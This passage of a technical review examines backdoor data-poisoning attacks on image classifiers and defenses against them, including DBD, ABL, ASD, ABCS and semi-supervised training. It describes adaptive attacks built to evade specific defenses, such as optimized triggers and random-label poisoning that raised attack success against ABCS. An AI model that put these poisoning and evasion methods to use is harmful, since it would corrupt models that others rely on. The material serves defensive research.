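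Huang and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about DBD. Their attacker has the whole clean dataset, pretrains an encoder g on it, and chooses a trigger t that gives triggered pictures similar features, far from those of every ordinary class. If G(x; t) is picture x with the trigger, c the average feature list of the triggered pictures, c_i the average for clean pictures of class i, and d the distance between two lists, the attacker minimises

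average of d( g(G(x; t)), c ) − average of d( c, c_i ),

where the first average runs over the M pictures to be poisoned and the second over the K classes. The small first term keeps the triggered pictures together, and the large second term keeps them away from everything else. A head could then recognise the group and learn its false label. The attacker was free to change every pixel, with no need to hide the trigger.

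Without a defense, the attack reached an ASR of 99.70 percent. Against DBD, its ASR was 1.02 percent, with a clean accuracy of 93.21 percent. Huang and colleagues think the trigger failed because the attacker had tuned it on one copy of the encoder, while the defender trained another from a new random start. That is plausible, but they did not report whether the triggered pictures formed a group in the attacker's copy, or whether the group disappeared in the defender's. The trigger may just have been poor. They also tuned it on only one copy, so the experiment doesn't cover an attacker who looks for a trigger that works across many copies.

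A later result shows that a new random start isn't enough protection by itself. Gao and colleagues designed a trigger to get past their own defense, ASD, rather than DBD. They made poisoned pictures cause only small changes in a clean model, which here too was trained separately from the defender's. DBD held the ASR to 0.8 percent or less when the trigger could change each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, but at 32 levels the ASR was 99.9 percent.

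### The 2023 retest

When Gao and colleagues introduced ASD in 2023, they reran DBD on three datasets. They added the input-aware attack (IAB) and Refool, which overlays a faint reflection like one in a photograph taken through a window. Without a defense, every attack in this table had an ASR above 98 percent.

| Attack | ASR with DBD, CIFAR-10 | ASR with DBD, GTSRB | ASR with DBD, ImageNet subset |
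|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.8% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Blend | 0.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| WaNet | 0% | 0% | 9.8% |
| IAB | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Refool | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

DBD failed completely in four of the fifteen tests, and the failures did not show up in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 91.6 percent under IAB, where DBD left the backdoor intact, and between 91.4 and 92.3 percent under the attacks that DBD stopped.

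The Blend result on the ImageNet subset contradicts the earlier paper. Huang and colleagues had reported 0.16 percent with the same poisoning rate and the same kind of trigger, a random noise pattern at one-tenth strength. Both groups used 30 classes, but each drew its own subset, and Gao and colleagues pretrained with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs instead of 100. A longer run gives the encoder more time to pick up a faint pattern, so the retest may not be a fair test of DBD as Huang and colleagues configured it. Longer pretraining doesn't always cause a failure, though, since Blend on CIFAR-10 stayed at 0.7 percent.

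Gao and colleagues blame the step that ranks the labels because it trains the head for ten epochs on the whole poisoned dataset, which they think risks implanting the backdoor.

This explanation is incomplete. DBD trained the head on every poisoned label in all fifteen tests, yet the final ASR was below 1 percent in ten of them. Gao and colleagues use a similar step in a version of ASD for defenders who have no clean pictures from their own dataset. This version freezes an encoder and trains the linear head on all of the poisoned CIFAR-10 data, though for only one epoch. Its final ASR was between 2.4 and 3.5 percent against BadNets, Blend and WaNet. Training the head on false labels seems dangerous only when the features reveal the trigger.

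An additional experiment by Gao and colleagues fits this narrower explanation. They tested an all-to-all attack, in which the false label depends on the true class. Triggered pictures of class 1 get label 2, those of class 2 get label 3, and so on, and those of the last class get label 1. On CIFAR-10 with IAB triggers, the ASR was 89.6 percent without a defense and 0.2 percent with DBD, although DBD had failed completely when all the triggered pictures shared one target label.

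A linear head would produce exactly this contrast if the trigger shifted the features of every picture by about the same amount. The trigger would then add a fixed number s_k to the score of each class k. With a single target label t, a large s_t is enough to make the backdoor work. In the all-to-all attack, the trigger has to move a picture of class i from i to i + 1. A clean picture of class i has the higher score for i, so the trigger must close that gap, which requires

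s_{i+1} − s_i > 0

for every class. But around the full circle of ten classes these differences add up to zero, because each s appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Ten positive numbers can't have a sum of zero. A linear head therefore can't learn the all-to-all backdoor from such a feature, however long it trains.

Two things weaken this argument. Nguyen and Tran trained their trigger generator with a penalty for triggers that work on images they weren't made for, so IAB triggers may not all shift the features in the same direction. The all-to-all attack is also harder for an ordinary network to learn, as its lower ASR without a defense indicates, so it might have failed during fine-tuning regardless of the head.

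The fine-tuning step may be partly responsible. Gao and colleagues report that the rate of poisoned samples in DBD's trusted half peaked at 9.2 percent under IAB. They don't make clear whether this is a share of the 25,000 trusted pictures, which would be 2,300, or of the 2,500 poisoned ones, which would be 230. Either number is several times what Turner and colleagues needed for a backdoor. The peak doesn't show when the poisoned pictures got in. If they were there at the first selection, the head had already learned the trigger, but if there were only a few at first and the number grew over later epochs, the repeated selection was mostly responsible.

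The results give some support to the second possibility. Apart from WaNet on the ImageNet subset, every ASR in the table is either below 1 percent or above 99 percent. A process that reinforces its own errors tends to produce such extremes, because a few poisoned pictures in the trusted half either drop out or bring in nearly all the others. Settling the question would require counting the poisoned pictures in the first trusted half under IAB and measuring the head's ASR before fine-tuning begins. Huang and colleagues made that count for their own attacks, but Gao and colleagues reported neither measurement for the runs that failed.

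## Deciding which labels to trust

DBD treats the labels of the samples with the lowest loss as reliable, whereas anti-backdoor learning (ABL), a defense from 2021, treats the samples with the lowest loss as poisoned. Both reduced the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 to a few percent, so each rule must suit the losses it is applied to.

ABL and DBD get their losses from different kinds of training. ABL trains a whole network in the ordinary way, on all the labels, so it learns the trigger within a few epochs, long before it can reliably distinguish dogs from cats. DBD trains only a small head on features learned without labels, and as long as those features hide the trigger, the head fits the false labels last.

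In ABL's network, the 250 poisoned dogs from the earlier example would soon have almost no loss, while many clean dogs would still have a substantial loss. In DBD's head, the same 250 pictures have by far the highest loss. The meaning of a low loss therefore depends on how the model was trained, which is why DBD failed when Huang and colleagues gave it a supervised encoder.

### Isolating what the network learns first

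*Anti-Backdoor Learning* compared the average loss of clean and poisoned samples under nine attacks, each of which poisoned 10 percent of CIFAR-10. The poisoned samples' loss fell faster under all nine attacks, and under six it was almost zero after two epochs.

Deleting the samples with the lowest loss early in training, the obvious defense, doesn't work well. Poisoned samples have a low loss on average, but some keep a high loss and escape deletion, and a few attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean samples also have a low loss.

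ABL first widens the gap. If ℓ is a sample's ordinary loss and γ a threshold, set to 0.5, it minimises

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ.

A sample trains normally while its loss is above the threshold, where the sign is positive. If the loss drops below the threshold, the sign turns negative and training pushes the loss back up. Clean samples therefore stay near the threshold, while the loss of poisoned samples, according to the paper, gets below it because it falls so much faster. That explanation is incomplete, since the sign also flips for poisoned samples. But the measured losses do show a gap between clean and poisoned samples, and ABL identified poisoned samples poorly without the threshold.

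After 20 of 100 epochs, ABL isolates the 1 percent of samples with the lowest loss, which is 500 pictures in CIFAR-10. For the remaining 80 epochs, it minimises the loss on all the other samples and maximises it on these 500. The network has learned the backdoor by epoch 20, and the second phase makes it unlearn the link between the trigger and the target label.

Five hundred pictures can be enough because all the poisoned samples share that link. Even with half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, ABL reduced the ASR of BadNets from 100 to 5.0 percent and that of Blend to 27.3 percent. With 70 percent poisoned, the ASR of BadNets was still 5.0 percent, but that of Blend rose to 62.3 percent.

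At the usual poisoning rate of 10 percent, ABL's average ASR over ten attacks was 7.69 percent, but it was 16.2 percent for Blend and 29.8 percent for an attack that combines features of several classes. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* suggests that a faint overlay like Blend's is harder to isolate because clean pictures can contain similar patterns.

ABL was less dependable in later tests. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) ran it five times against each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Against WaNet, the average ASR was 60 percent with a standard deviation of 49, which suggests that ABL stopped the backdoor in some runs and missed it completely in others. ABL assumes that the network learns poisoned samples faster than clean ones, but WaNet's trigger is a faint warp of the image, which is slow to learn.

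### Growing a trusted pool from a few verified pictures

ASD, the 2023 method of Gao and colleagues, starts with a trusted pool of ten verified pictures per class, or 100 on CIFAR-10. All other pictures go into the suspect pool, where the network can use them but not their labels. Because the network hasn't trained on the false labels, a high loss indicates a label that doesn't fit the picture, as it does in DBD. At this point, ASD assumes that a poisoned picture still resembles its true class more than its target class.

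A hundred labeled pictures are too few to train a good classifier, so ASD enlarges the trusted pool in stages. In the first stage, it adds the ten lowest-loss samples from each class every five epochs. Selecting by class keeps the pool balanced, because if ASD ranked the whole dataset together this early, most of the added samples would come from the classes easiest for the network, and the harder classes would still have too few labeled examples.

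In the second stage ASD ranks all the samples together and trusts the half with the lowest loss. By now the network knows every class reasonably well, and a ranking of the whole dataset copes better with a large amount of poison than one within each class. Suppose the attacker poisons a share q of each of the nine classes other than airplanes. The label "airplane" then covers 5,000 genuine airplanes and 45,000q false ones. The better half of that group has

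(5,000 + 45,000q) / 2

pictures, which is more than 5,000 once q exceeds one ninth. Beyond that point, keeping half of each class would let in false labels even if the ranking were perfect. In the dataset as a whole, at least half the labels remain correct until q reaches five ninths.

### Clean hard samples and the meta-split

The second stage leaves out many clean hard samples, which are unaltered, correctly labeled pictures that the network still fits badly. An example is a picture of a dog half hidden behind a chair or photographed from an odd angle. These samples are worth recovering because they help the network learn where one class ends and another begins. But their loss can be as high as a poisoned picture's, so no threshold on the loss will separate the two.

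ASD's third stage, the meta-split, separates them by how quickly the loss falls. ASD makes a copy of the current network and trains it for one epoch on the whole dataset with all the labels, including the false ones. If w stands for the weights before this epoch and w′ for the copy's weights after it, each sample gets the score

Δ_i = L( f_w(x_i), y_i ) − L( f_w′(x_i), y_i ).

ASD marks the samples with the smallest Δ as trusted and discards the copy. The main network never trains on the suspect labels during this test, so it doesn't learn the backdoor from the test.

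The following losses are invented, but they show how the rule works.

| Sample | Loss before | Loss after one epoch | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean dog | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Hard clean dog | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Poisoned dog labeled "airplane" | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

A threshold on the loss before the extra epoch would have to lie between 2.8 and 3.0 to keep the hard dog and reject the poisoned one. Their drops in loss differ by a factor of ten. In one epoch, the copy can learn a trigger that thousands of pictures share, but it makes little progress on an odd view of a dog because the dataset has few similar pictures. The easy dog also stays in the trusted pool, because its loss starts near zero and can barely drop.

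The meta-split uses the observations behind both DBD and ABL. A poisoned sample has a high loss in a network that hasn't learned its false label, and a low loss soon after a network starts training on that label. A sample gets a large Δ only if its loss is high before this training and low soon after it starts.

Poison could get through if it produced only a small fall in loss. This could happen if the copy learned the trigger slowly, or if a poisoned picture's label already fitted well, as it can when the attacker leaves labels correct. Gao and colleagues tested the first possibility with the adaptive attack that defeated DBD at its higher strength, since a trigger that barely changes a model should also make the loss fall slowly. ASD withstood the attack, though the attacker had tuned the trigger on only one model.

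In the 2023 tests, ASD's average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 1.1 percent. Gao and colleagues also tried leaving out stages and found that the method did best with all three. This fits their purposes, since the first builds a classifier good enough to rank the data, the second gives it many more labels, and the third returns the difficult ones. Later comparisons were less favorable to ASD. Zhao and Wressnegger measured an average ASR of 8.8 percent over eight attacks.

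### When the seeds themselves are poisoned

ASD's first ranking depends entirely on the seeds. Gao and colleagues tested ASD with some poisoned seeds, as would happen if the defender's check failed. With four poisoned seeds, the ASR rose to about 99 percent under both the Blend and label-consistent attacks.

The four poisoned pictures among the 100 seeds all have the target label, so they make up four of the ten seeds for that class. The network learns from them that the trigger means "airplane". Other triggered pictures with that label then get a low loss, and ASD adds them to the trusted pool in its next selections.

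A defender who skipped the check and drew the seeds at random would often make this mistake. With 5 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, 7,250 pictures are labeled "airplane", and 2,500 of them contain the trigger. Ten random draws from these pictures would include about 3.4 with the trigger on average, and four or more nearly half the time.

Checking the seeds by eye should catch most false labels, such as a dog labeled "airplane". It is less reliable against a clean-label attack, where every label is correct and the inspector has to notice the trigger itself. If the attacker has poisoned a quarter of the target class, as in Huang and colleagues' tests, ten pictures chosen at random from that class will include at least four poisoned ones about 22 percent of the time. The clean seeds that ASD requires must therefore be free of triggers as well as correctly labeled.

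### Splitting the data without clean seeds

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense*, aimed to keep the benefit of clean hard samples without needing any verified pictures. Their method, BSD, judges each sample both by the meaning of the picture and by statistics of its loss. The paper's lay summary describes these as how the model understands an example and how difficult it is to learn.

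BSD adapts its first test from open-set recognition, the task of deciding whether an input belongs to any of the classes a model has learned. Shen and colleagues also use the target label, which they consider easier to obtain than clean data. In an attack with a single target, this narrows the search to the pictures with that label. If the target is airplane, a model that has learned the other nine classes should recognise a poisoned dog as belonging to one of them, since it still looks like a dog, but should place a genuine airplane outside them all. The test assumes that the trigger leaves the content of the picture recognisable. It also can't detect a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned airplanes really are airplanes.

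The second test, which Shen and colleagues call altruistic model-based splitting, assumes that a network's loss behaves differently on poisoned and clean samples. Using two tests with different assumptions helps because a trigger that gets past one may still fail the other. It helps less if the attacker can disturb both tests at once, for example with a trigger that makes a picture look like the target class and is also slow to learn.

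Shen and colleagues report that BSD beats existing defenses by more than 20 percent in average defense effectiveness rating, or DER. This score combines the fall in ASR with the fall in clean accuracy, ΔACC:

DER = [ max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1 ] / 2.

A defense that changes nothing scores 50 percent, and one that removes a fully effective backdoor without any loss of accuracy scores 100. If the 20 percent means percentage points and accuracy is equal, BSD's ASR is about 40 points lower. An average difference that large probably means the other defenses failed outright against some attacks, rather than that BSD was a little better against all of them.

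*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) instead uses CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web, to judge which samples are clean. This relies on CLIP recognising the classes reasonably well and not having learned the same trigger.

Two more methods train a backdoored model on purpose. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* introduces Harvey, which repeatedly trains a reference model on samples suspected of being poisoned. The model learns the backdoor better each time, which exposes more of the poison. *Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses backdoored models and a benign one to split the data, then assigns the poisoned part to an extra "trap" class. The final model puts triggered pictures in that class instead of the attacker's target class. Like ABL, both methods need the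 trigger to be easy to learn.

### Keeping the samples that stay uncertain

Zhao and Wressnegger's method, anti-backdoor coreset selection (ABCS), goes furthest in this direction. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that is nearly as useful for training as the whole. Researchers usually build one to save computation, and many selection methods favor samples the model is uncertain about, because training on the others changes it little. Zhao and Wressnegger noticed that these methods already tend to leave out poisoned samples, because a network quickly becomes certain about them.

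They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the network gives class c the probability p_c, the entropy of its prediction is

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

With ten classes, the entropy of a prediction ranges from 0, when the network assigns all the probability to one class, to ln 10, or about 2.3, when it assigns every class the same probability. A prediction of 99 percent "airplane", with the rest spread evenly, has an entropy of 0.08. A prediction of 60 percent "dog" and 40 percent "cat" has an entropy of 0.67.

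Entropy doesn't use the label, so a dog image with the trigger has low entropy whether the network confidently classifies it as an airplane or as a dog. The dangerous case is when the network has half learned the trigger and is uncertain between the two classes.

A single measurement is unreliable for that reason and also because, late in training, the network's predictions have low entropy on most clean samples too. When Zhao and Wressnegger selected 40 percent of the data by its entropy at one epoch, the selection often contained many pictures poisoned by Blend. Using the cumulative entropy, which is the average over many epochs, brought the share of poisoned pictures close to zero.

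ABCS first trains a network on the whole poisoned dataset for ten epochs, which gives the network time to begin learning triggers that take longer to learn. It then computes the average entropy of the samples whose labels match the network's predictions. The number of samples with entropy above this average sets the size of the coreset, the set of samples that ABCS keeps.

Each of the next 40 epochs has three steps:

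1. The network trains on the whole dataset with all its labels.
2. It trains again, at a tenth of the learning rate, on the samples with above-average entropy, using labels softened to keep those samples uncertain. A penalty limits how far the weights can move.
3. ABCS measures the entropy of every sample, rescales the values to lie between 0 and 1, and adds them to the running total.

The softened labels in the second step are very weak. With ten classes, the target probability is 0.19 for the labeled class and 0.09 for each of the others. Zhao and Wressnegger call this step unlearning. It has little effect on most poisoned samples because the network is already certain about them, so the gap between poisoned and clean samples grows. Without the warm-up and this step, cumulative entropy didn't fully exclude the pictures poisoned by WaNet.

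Finally, ABCS keeps the samples with the highest totals and trains a new network on them from scratch, in the ordinary way. It discards the other samples and the network used to select samples. It has no suspect pool and no encoder trained without labels.

ABCS keeps the half or so of the data that is hardest for its network, which is almost the reverse of DBD's rule of trusting the half that is easiest for its head. Clean hard samples are among the first that ABCS selects, whereas ASD needs a separate stage to recover them. ABCS leaves out many easy clean pictures instead, but these are mostly replaceable because the dataset contains others like them.

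On CIFAR-10 with 5 percent of the data poisoned, ABCS kept about 55 percent of the pictures. Its average clean accuracy over eight attacks was 94.38 percent, compared with 94.41 percent for training without a defense. The average attack success rate was 1.84 percent.

The weakest result was 5.71 percent, against Adaptive-Blend. This attack shows the network only parts of a faint overlay during training and uses a stronger version at test time, so the network takes longer to become certain about the poisoned samples. About 0.54 percent of that coreset, or roughly 150 pictures, was poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that this result needs improvement and that their method has no theoretical foundation.

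The size of the coreset varied a good deal with the dataset. Under Blend, ABCS kept 33 percent of the traffic signs in GTSRB but 82 percent of Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs. When Zhao and Wressnegger included misclassified samples in the average used to set the threshold, ABCS kept only 49 percent of Tiny-ImageNet, and clean accuracy fell from 61.1 to 38.5 percent.

### Poison that is slow to learn

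ABL and ABCS are less reliable when little of the data is poisoned, because a network takes longer to learn a trigger that rarely appears. In ABCS's tests, a poisoning rate of 1 percent slightly increased the risk of poisoned pictures in the coreset, although the ASR stayed below 5 percent. In contrast, a low poisoning rate makes false labels easier for DBD to find, as long as the features don't capture the trigger.

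DBD relies on data augmentation to damage the trigger, but Zhao and Wressnegger turn it off while selecting the coreset because they want the network to learn the trigger quickly.

An attacker who knows about ABCS will try to keep the network uncertain about the poisoned pictures. Zhao and Wressnegger first let the attacker poison the pictures with the highest cumulative entropy in the clean dataset. The ASR after the defense stayed below 7 percent for five of the seven attacks, evidently because even hard pictures become easy once they contain a strong trigger. It rose to 11.7 percent for Adaptive-Blend and 8.2 percent for LF, an attack with a smooth, low-frequency pattern.

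In another attack, which did more damage, the attacker gives some of the triggered pictures random labels instead of the target label. This weakens the link between the trigger and the target label, so the network learns it more slowly. Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR) without a defense, then with ABCS.

| Attack | 10% random labels | 30% random labels | 50% random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
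| BadNets | 99.3 / 3.4 | 92.0 / 6.6 | 73.2 / 16.6 |
| IAB | 98.8 / 5.7 | 89.5 / 9.8 | 71.3 / 30.0 |
| LF | 97.0 / 8.9 | 88.0 / 11.5 | 71.4 / 24.0 |
| WaNet | 90.5 / 3.3 | 80.9 / 3.4 | 78.6 / 8.7 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 65.6 / 13.9 | 34.4 / 15.9 | 33.1 / 15.7 |

Zhao and Wressnegger emphasise the trade-off that more random labels weaken the attack against an undefended network. They describe the results at 10 percent as strong robustness. But an attacker who expects this defense cares about the success rate against the defended network, the second number in each cell. For four of the five attacks in the table, that rate is highest when half the labels are random. IAB then succeeds 30 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent when all its poisoned pictures have the target label.

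The same trick should be much less useful against DBD or the first two stages of ASD. A randomly chosen label is usually as wrong for a picture of a dog as "airplane" is, so it still produces a high loss in a model that recognises the dog and hasn't learned the trigger. To get past those rules, the attacker has to change the features or make the label fit the picture.

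## Training on suspicious samples without their labels

Deleting the suspect pool would throw away mostly clean pictures. When Huang and colleagues ran DBD on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 poisoned pictures, nearly all of them ended up in the suspect half, but about nine in ten of the 25,000 pictures there were clean. The network can still learn from the suspect pictures if it predicts their labels itself.

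The poisoned pictures are useful too. In the earlier example, the attacker put the trigger on 250 pictures in each of the nine classes other than "airplane", or 2,250 in all. Suppose 40 of these slip into the trusted pool with their false label, and the model guesses the other 2,210 correctly. For every triggered picture with the false label "airplane", the network then sees 55 with the correct label. The trigger no longer predicts "airplane", and a network that relied on it would do worse in training. Deleting the suspect pool would leave only the 40 triggered pictures with the false label.

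### How MixMatch uses unlabeled pictures

DBD trains on the two pools with a semi-supervised method from the paper *MixMatch* (2019). The method first makes several randomly altered copies of each unlabeled picture and averages the network's predictions for them. For example, the network might give one copy of a dog picture probabilities of 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for airplane, and another copy 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The average is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

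MixMatch then sharpens the average, which pushes the network to commit to an answer. If p_c is the average probability of class c, the sharpened guess is

q_c = p_c^(1/T) / Σ_k p_k^(1/T),

where T is a temperature. At T = 1 nothing changes, and as T approaches 0 the leading class takes all the probability. At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, with a sum of 0.46, so the guess becomes about 0.78 for dog, 0.20 for cat and 0.02 for airplane.

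Next, MixMatch blends each picture, labeled or not, with a randomly chosen partner, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = m x₁ + (1 − m) x₂ and ỹ = m y₁ + (1 − m) y₂.

The weight m is drawn at random from a distribution. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) lists the settings a user has to choose: the temperature, the number of altered copies and the parameter of that distribution. Blending weakens a trigger and often ties it partly to another class.

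Finally, MixMatch adds two losses. The labeled pictures contribute the usual cross-entropy, L_X. With C classes, N unlabeled pictures, guesses q and predictions p, the unlabeled ones contribute

L_U = (1 / CN) Σ ‖q − p‖²,

and the total is L_X + λL_U. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities can't exceed 2, so with ten classes the loss on one unlabeled picture is at most 0.2 before weighting. Cross-entropy has no upper limit. A wrong guess can therefore add only a limited amount to the loss.

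Before fine-tuning, DBD's head is about 82 percent accurate, and it does best on the trusted half. If it gets nearly all of that half right, it gets only about 64 percent of the suspect half right, so DBD starts with many wrong guesses. Most of these errors probably do little lasting harm because they scatter over many classes, but errors that give many triggered pictures the same wrong label are dangerous.

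### When the guesses bring the backdoor back

A few poisoned pictures in the trusted pool can cause this kind of error, and each wrong guess then strengthens the link between the trigger and "airplane".

Sharpening can turn a slightly higher probability for one class into near certainty. With only two classes, dog and airplane, sharpening at T = 0.5 squares the odds between them, so a probability above one half rises and one below it falls. If we simplify by assuming that the network learns to match each sharpened guess before it makes the next, a probability of 0.55 for airplane becomes 0.60, 0.69, 0.83 and 0.96 over four rounds, while a probability of 0.45 falls to 0.04. This may help explain DBD's all-or-nothing results in the 2023 retest.

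Averaging over altered copies can keep a guessed probability below the level at which sharpening would raise it, if some of the copies lose the trigger. Suppose the network gives "airplane" a probability of 0.8 when the patch is present and 0.1 when cropping has removed it. The average over one copy of each kind is 0.45, which sharpening lowers to 0.40. A pattern that covers the whole picture survives in both copies, so the average stays at 0.8 and sharpening raises it to 0.94.

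In self-training, a teacher model guesses labels, a student trains on the most confident guesses, and the student becomes the next teacher. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, tested this method with a first teacher that already had the backdoor. That teacher learned from a fifth of CIFAR-10, with 10 percent of those pictures poisoned, and had an ASR of 100 percent. They then dropped all the original labels and used only guesses.

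The attack success rate fell to 0.81 percent when the student trained only on clean unlabeled pictures, but it stayed at 100 percent when a tenth of the unlabeled pictures contained the trigger, because the teacher recognised the trigger and gave those pictures the target label again.

Pal and colleagues tried strong augmentation, cropping away half of each originally labeled picture and turning the remaining half upside down before the teacher predicted the label. With 1 percent of the unlabeled pictures poisoned, this cut the ASR to 2.4 percent for a grey patch and 5.0 percent for a coloured one, but accuracy fell from about 82 to 71–73 percent. With 10 percent poisoned, the ASR was still 75.0 and 50.9 percent. One likely reason is that the unlabeled pictures were not augmented this way before the teacher predicted their labels, so their triggers were intact.

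In another version, Pal and colleagues used an encoder trained with SimCLR to produce the first pseudo-labels. They sorted its features into ten groups and used the most common label in each group as the pseudo-label for the whole group. Against the grey patch, with 10 percent of the data poisoned, the ASR was 0.92 percent and accuracy was 72 percent. They call the result preliminary, and it covers only one attack, but it supports DBD's approach of training the encoder without labels before guessing any labels.

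### A poisoned model that corrects the guesses

A model that has learned the backdoor can help a defender because it recognises the trigger. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains two networks. The Victim learns mainly from suspicious samples, those on which its predictions have low entropy, and becomes very sensitive to the trigger. The Beneficiary, the network the defender wants to use, trains for 100 epochs on the remaining samples and then for another 100 on all samples, with guessed labels for the suspicious ones.

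During the first 100 epochs, the Beneficiary trains with an augmentation called AttentionMix. AttentionMix finds the region of a picture that most strongly activates the network and blends it with the same region of another picture. In a poisoned picture, the region that activates the network most is often the trigger.

In the last 100 epochs, the Victim corrects the Beneficiary's guesses. If ŷ is the guess, with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest, and p_V is the Victim's prediction, the corrected label is

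y′ = clip(ŷ − p_V, 0, 1),

where clip replaces negative values with 0. Suppose the Victim sees a triggered dog and gives "airplane" a probability of 0.97 and "dog" 0.01. If the Beneficiary guesses "airplane", only 0.03 of that label remains, so the mistake has almost no influence on training. If it guesses "dog", 0.99 remains. The correction also weakens the label of any clean picture that the Victim happens to classify correctly, but in the tests it changed accuracy by less than half a point.

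Zhu and colleagues added the parts one at a time on CIFAR-10, with 10 percent of the data poisoned. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Version | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | IAB | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train only on unsuspicious samples | 10.0 | 76.7 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 2.7 |
| Add AttentionMix | 0.4 | 1.4 | 25.2 | 50.0 | 2.1 |
| Add suspicious samples with guessed labels | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 28.8 | 3.3 |
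| Correct those guesses with the Victim | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Correct the trusted labels too | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The AttentionMix experiments compare results before and after the suspicious pictures are returned to training, which the DBD experiments do not. Returning them without their labels cut WaNet's attack success rate from 25.2 to 1.2 percent and raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points, depending on the attack. This is good evidence that correct guesses on triggered pictures weaken a backdoor.

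The ASR rose by about a point or less for the other three attacks, which is too small to prove much. Zhu and colleagues attribute the increases to poisoned pictures that the Beneficiary guessed to be in the target class. The IAB result is stronger evidence of feedback, because the ASR was still 28.8 percent with uncorrected guesses and fell to 1.4 percent once the Victim corrected them.

In the full comparison, across seven attack settings on CIFAR-10, the ASR never exceeded 1.13 percent and accuracy stayed near 94 percent. Zhu and colleagues also ran DBD, whose ASR under IAB was 17.6 percent. That is far from both extremes, so the tipping point can't explain every DBD failure. The correction also works only if the Victim has learned the trigger, so triggers that a model learns slowly are a risk here, as they are for anti-backdoor learning.

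### Attacks through unlabeled pictures

*The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2022) studies an attacker who can poison only the unlabeled data. It assumes that the developer checks a small labeled set carefully and collects a large unlabeled one from the web. The attacker adds a faint, repetitive pattern to unlabeled pictures of the target class, such as airplanes. The model learns to recognize airplanes from its clean labels, so it correctly guesses that the poisoned pictures are airplanes. Further training on those guesses teaches the model to associate the pattern with the class.

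On CIFAR-10, 100 poisoned pictures, or 0.2 percent of the training set, gave an ASR of 96.8 percent against MixMatch, even though the developer had 4,000 clean labels. The ASR exceeded 80 percent in 14 of 18 combinations of dataset and learning method, and was between about 50 and 57 percent in the other four. It was highest, at 97.1 percent, both on street-number pictures with FixMatch and on CIFAR-100 with ReMixMatch, a successor to MixMatch with stronger augmentation. FixMatch uses the network's predicted label for a picture only if the network's confidence passes a threshold, and then trains the network to predict the same label for a heavily altered copy.

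Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that blending pictures lowers the ASR by weakening the trigger. The protection must be limited, since MixMatch blends pictures too.

Older attacks mostly failed in this setting. A small patch on pictures of the target class had a success rate of only 15.3 percent against MixMatch on CIFAR-10, because the random alterations often removed or covered it. Fixed triggers on pictures of other classes failed completely. Without the attacker's labels, the model gave those pictures several different labels, so it didn't associate the trigger with any one class. Even the successful attack became weaker when the attacker poisoned too many pictures, because the model then gave some of them labels other than the target.

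Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, tracked the model's guessed labels during training. They used FixMatch with 250 labeled CIFAR-10 pictures and poisoned 500 unlabeled pictures of the target class. Before adding the trigger, they distorted these 500 pictures by different amounts to make them harder to recognise.

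With weak or moderate distortion, the share of poisoned pictures that FixMatch confidently placed in the target class grew steadily at first. Then nearly all the poisoned pictures quickly moved there, including ones that FixMatch had confidently placed elsewhere. The ASR, low until then, rose quickly and stayed high. FixMatch assigns all the probability to the most likely class, as MixMatch's sharpening does when T approaches 0, so this sudden shift fits the tipping point described above.

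With moderate distortion, the semi-supervised attack had an average success rate of 93.6 percent, compared with 82.6 percent when the same pictures had fixed, correct labels in supervised training. Strong distortion made the supervised attack more effective but made the semi-supervised one fail, because the pseudo-labels for the poisoned pictures spread over many classes and the network learned to ignore the trigger. Connor and Emanuele suggest that a defender could remove samples whose pseudo-labels change quickly, but they didn't test this.

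Later work extends the threat to training with no labels. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) considers an attacker who poisons a small part of the training data for a network that learns to sort pictures into groups.

### When the withheld label was correct

Unlike the developer in these studies, a defender who uses DBD has no labeled set known to be clean, because the attacker may have altered any of the labels.

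The studies give reason to hope that DBD can resist dirty-label attacks. The failed attacks in Shejwalkar and colleagues' study used data much like DBD's suspect pool, which is full of triggered pictures from other classes without their false labels. But the model in that study learned to make its first label guesses from a clean labeled set. Such attacks are likely to fail against DBD only if very little poison reaches its trusted pool and its learned features do not capture the trigger.

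The successful attacks, by contrast, use pictures that really belong to the target class, so withholding the labels does little to stop them. Training on an airplane picture that contains the trigger teaches the network to associate the trigger with "airplane", whether that label comes from the dataset or from the network's own prediction. Many such pictures would probably enter the trusted pool anyway, because their labels are correct.

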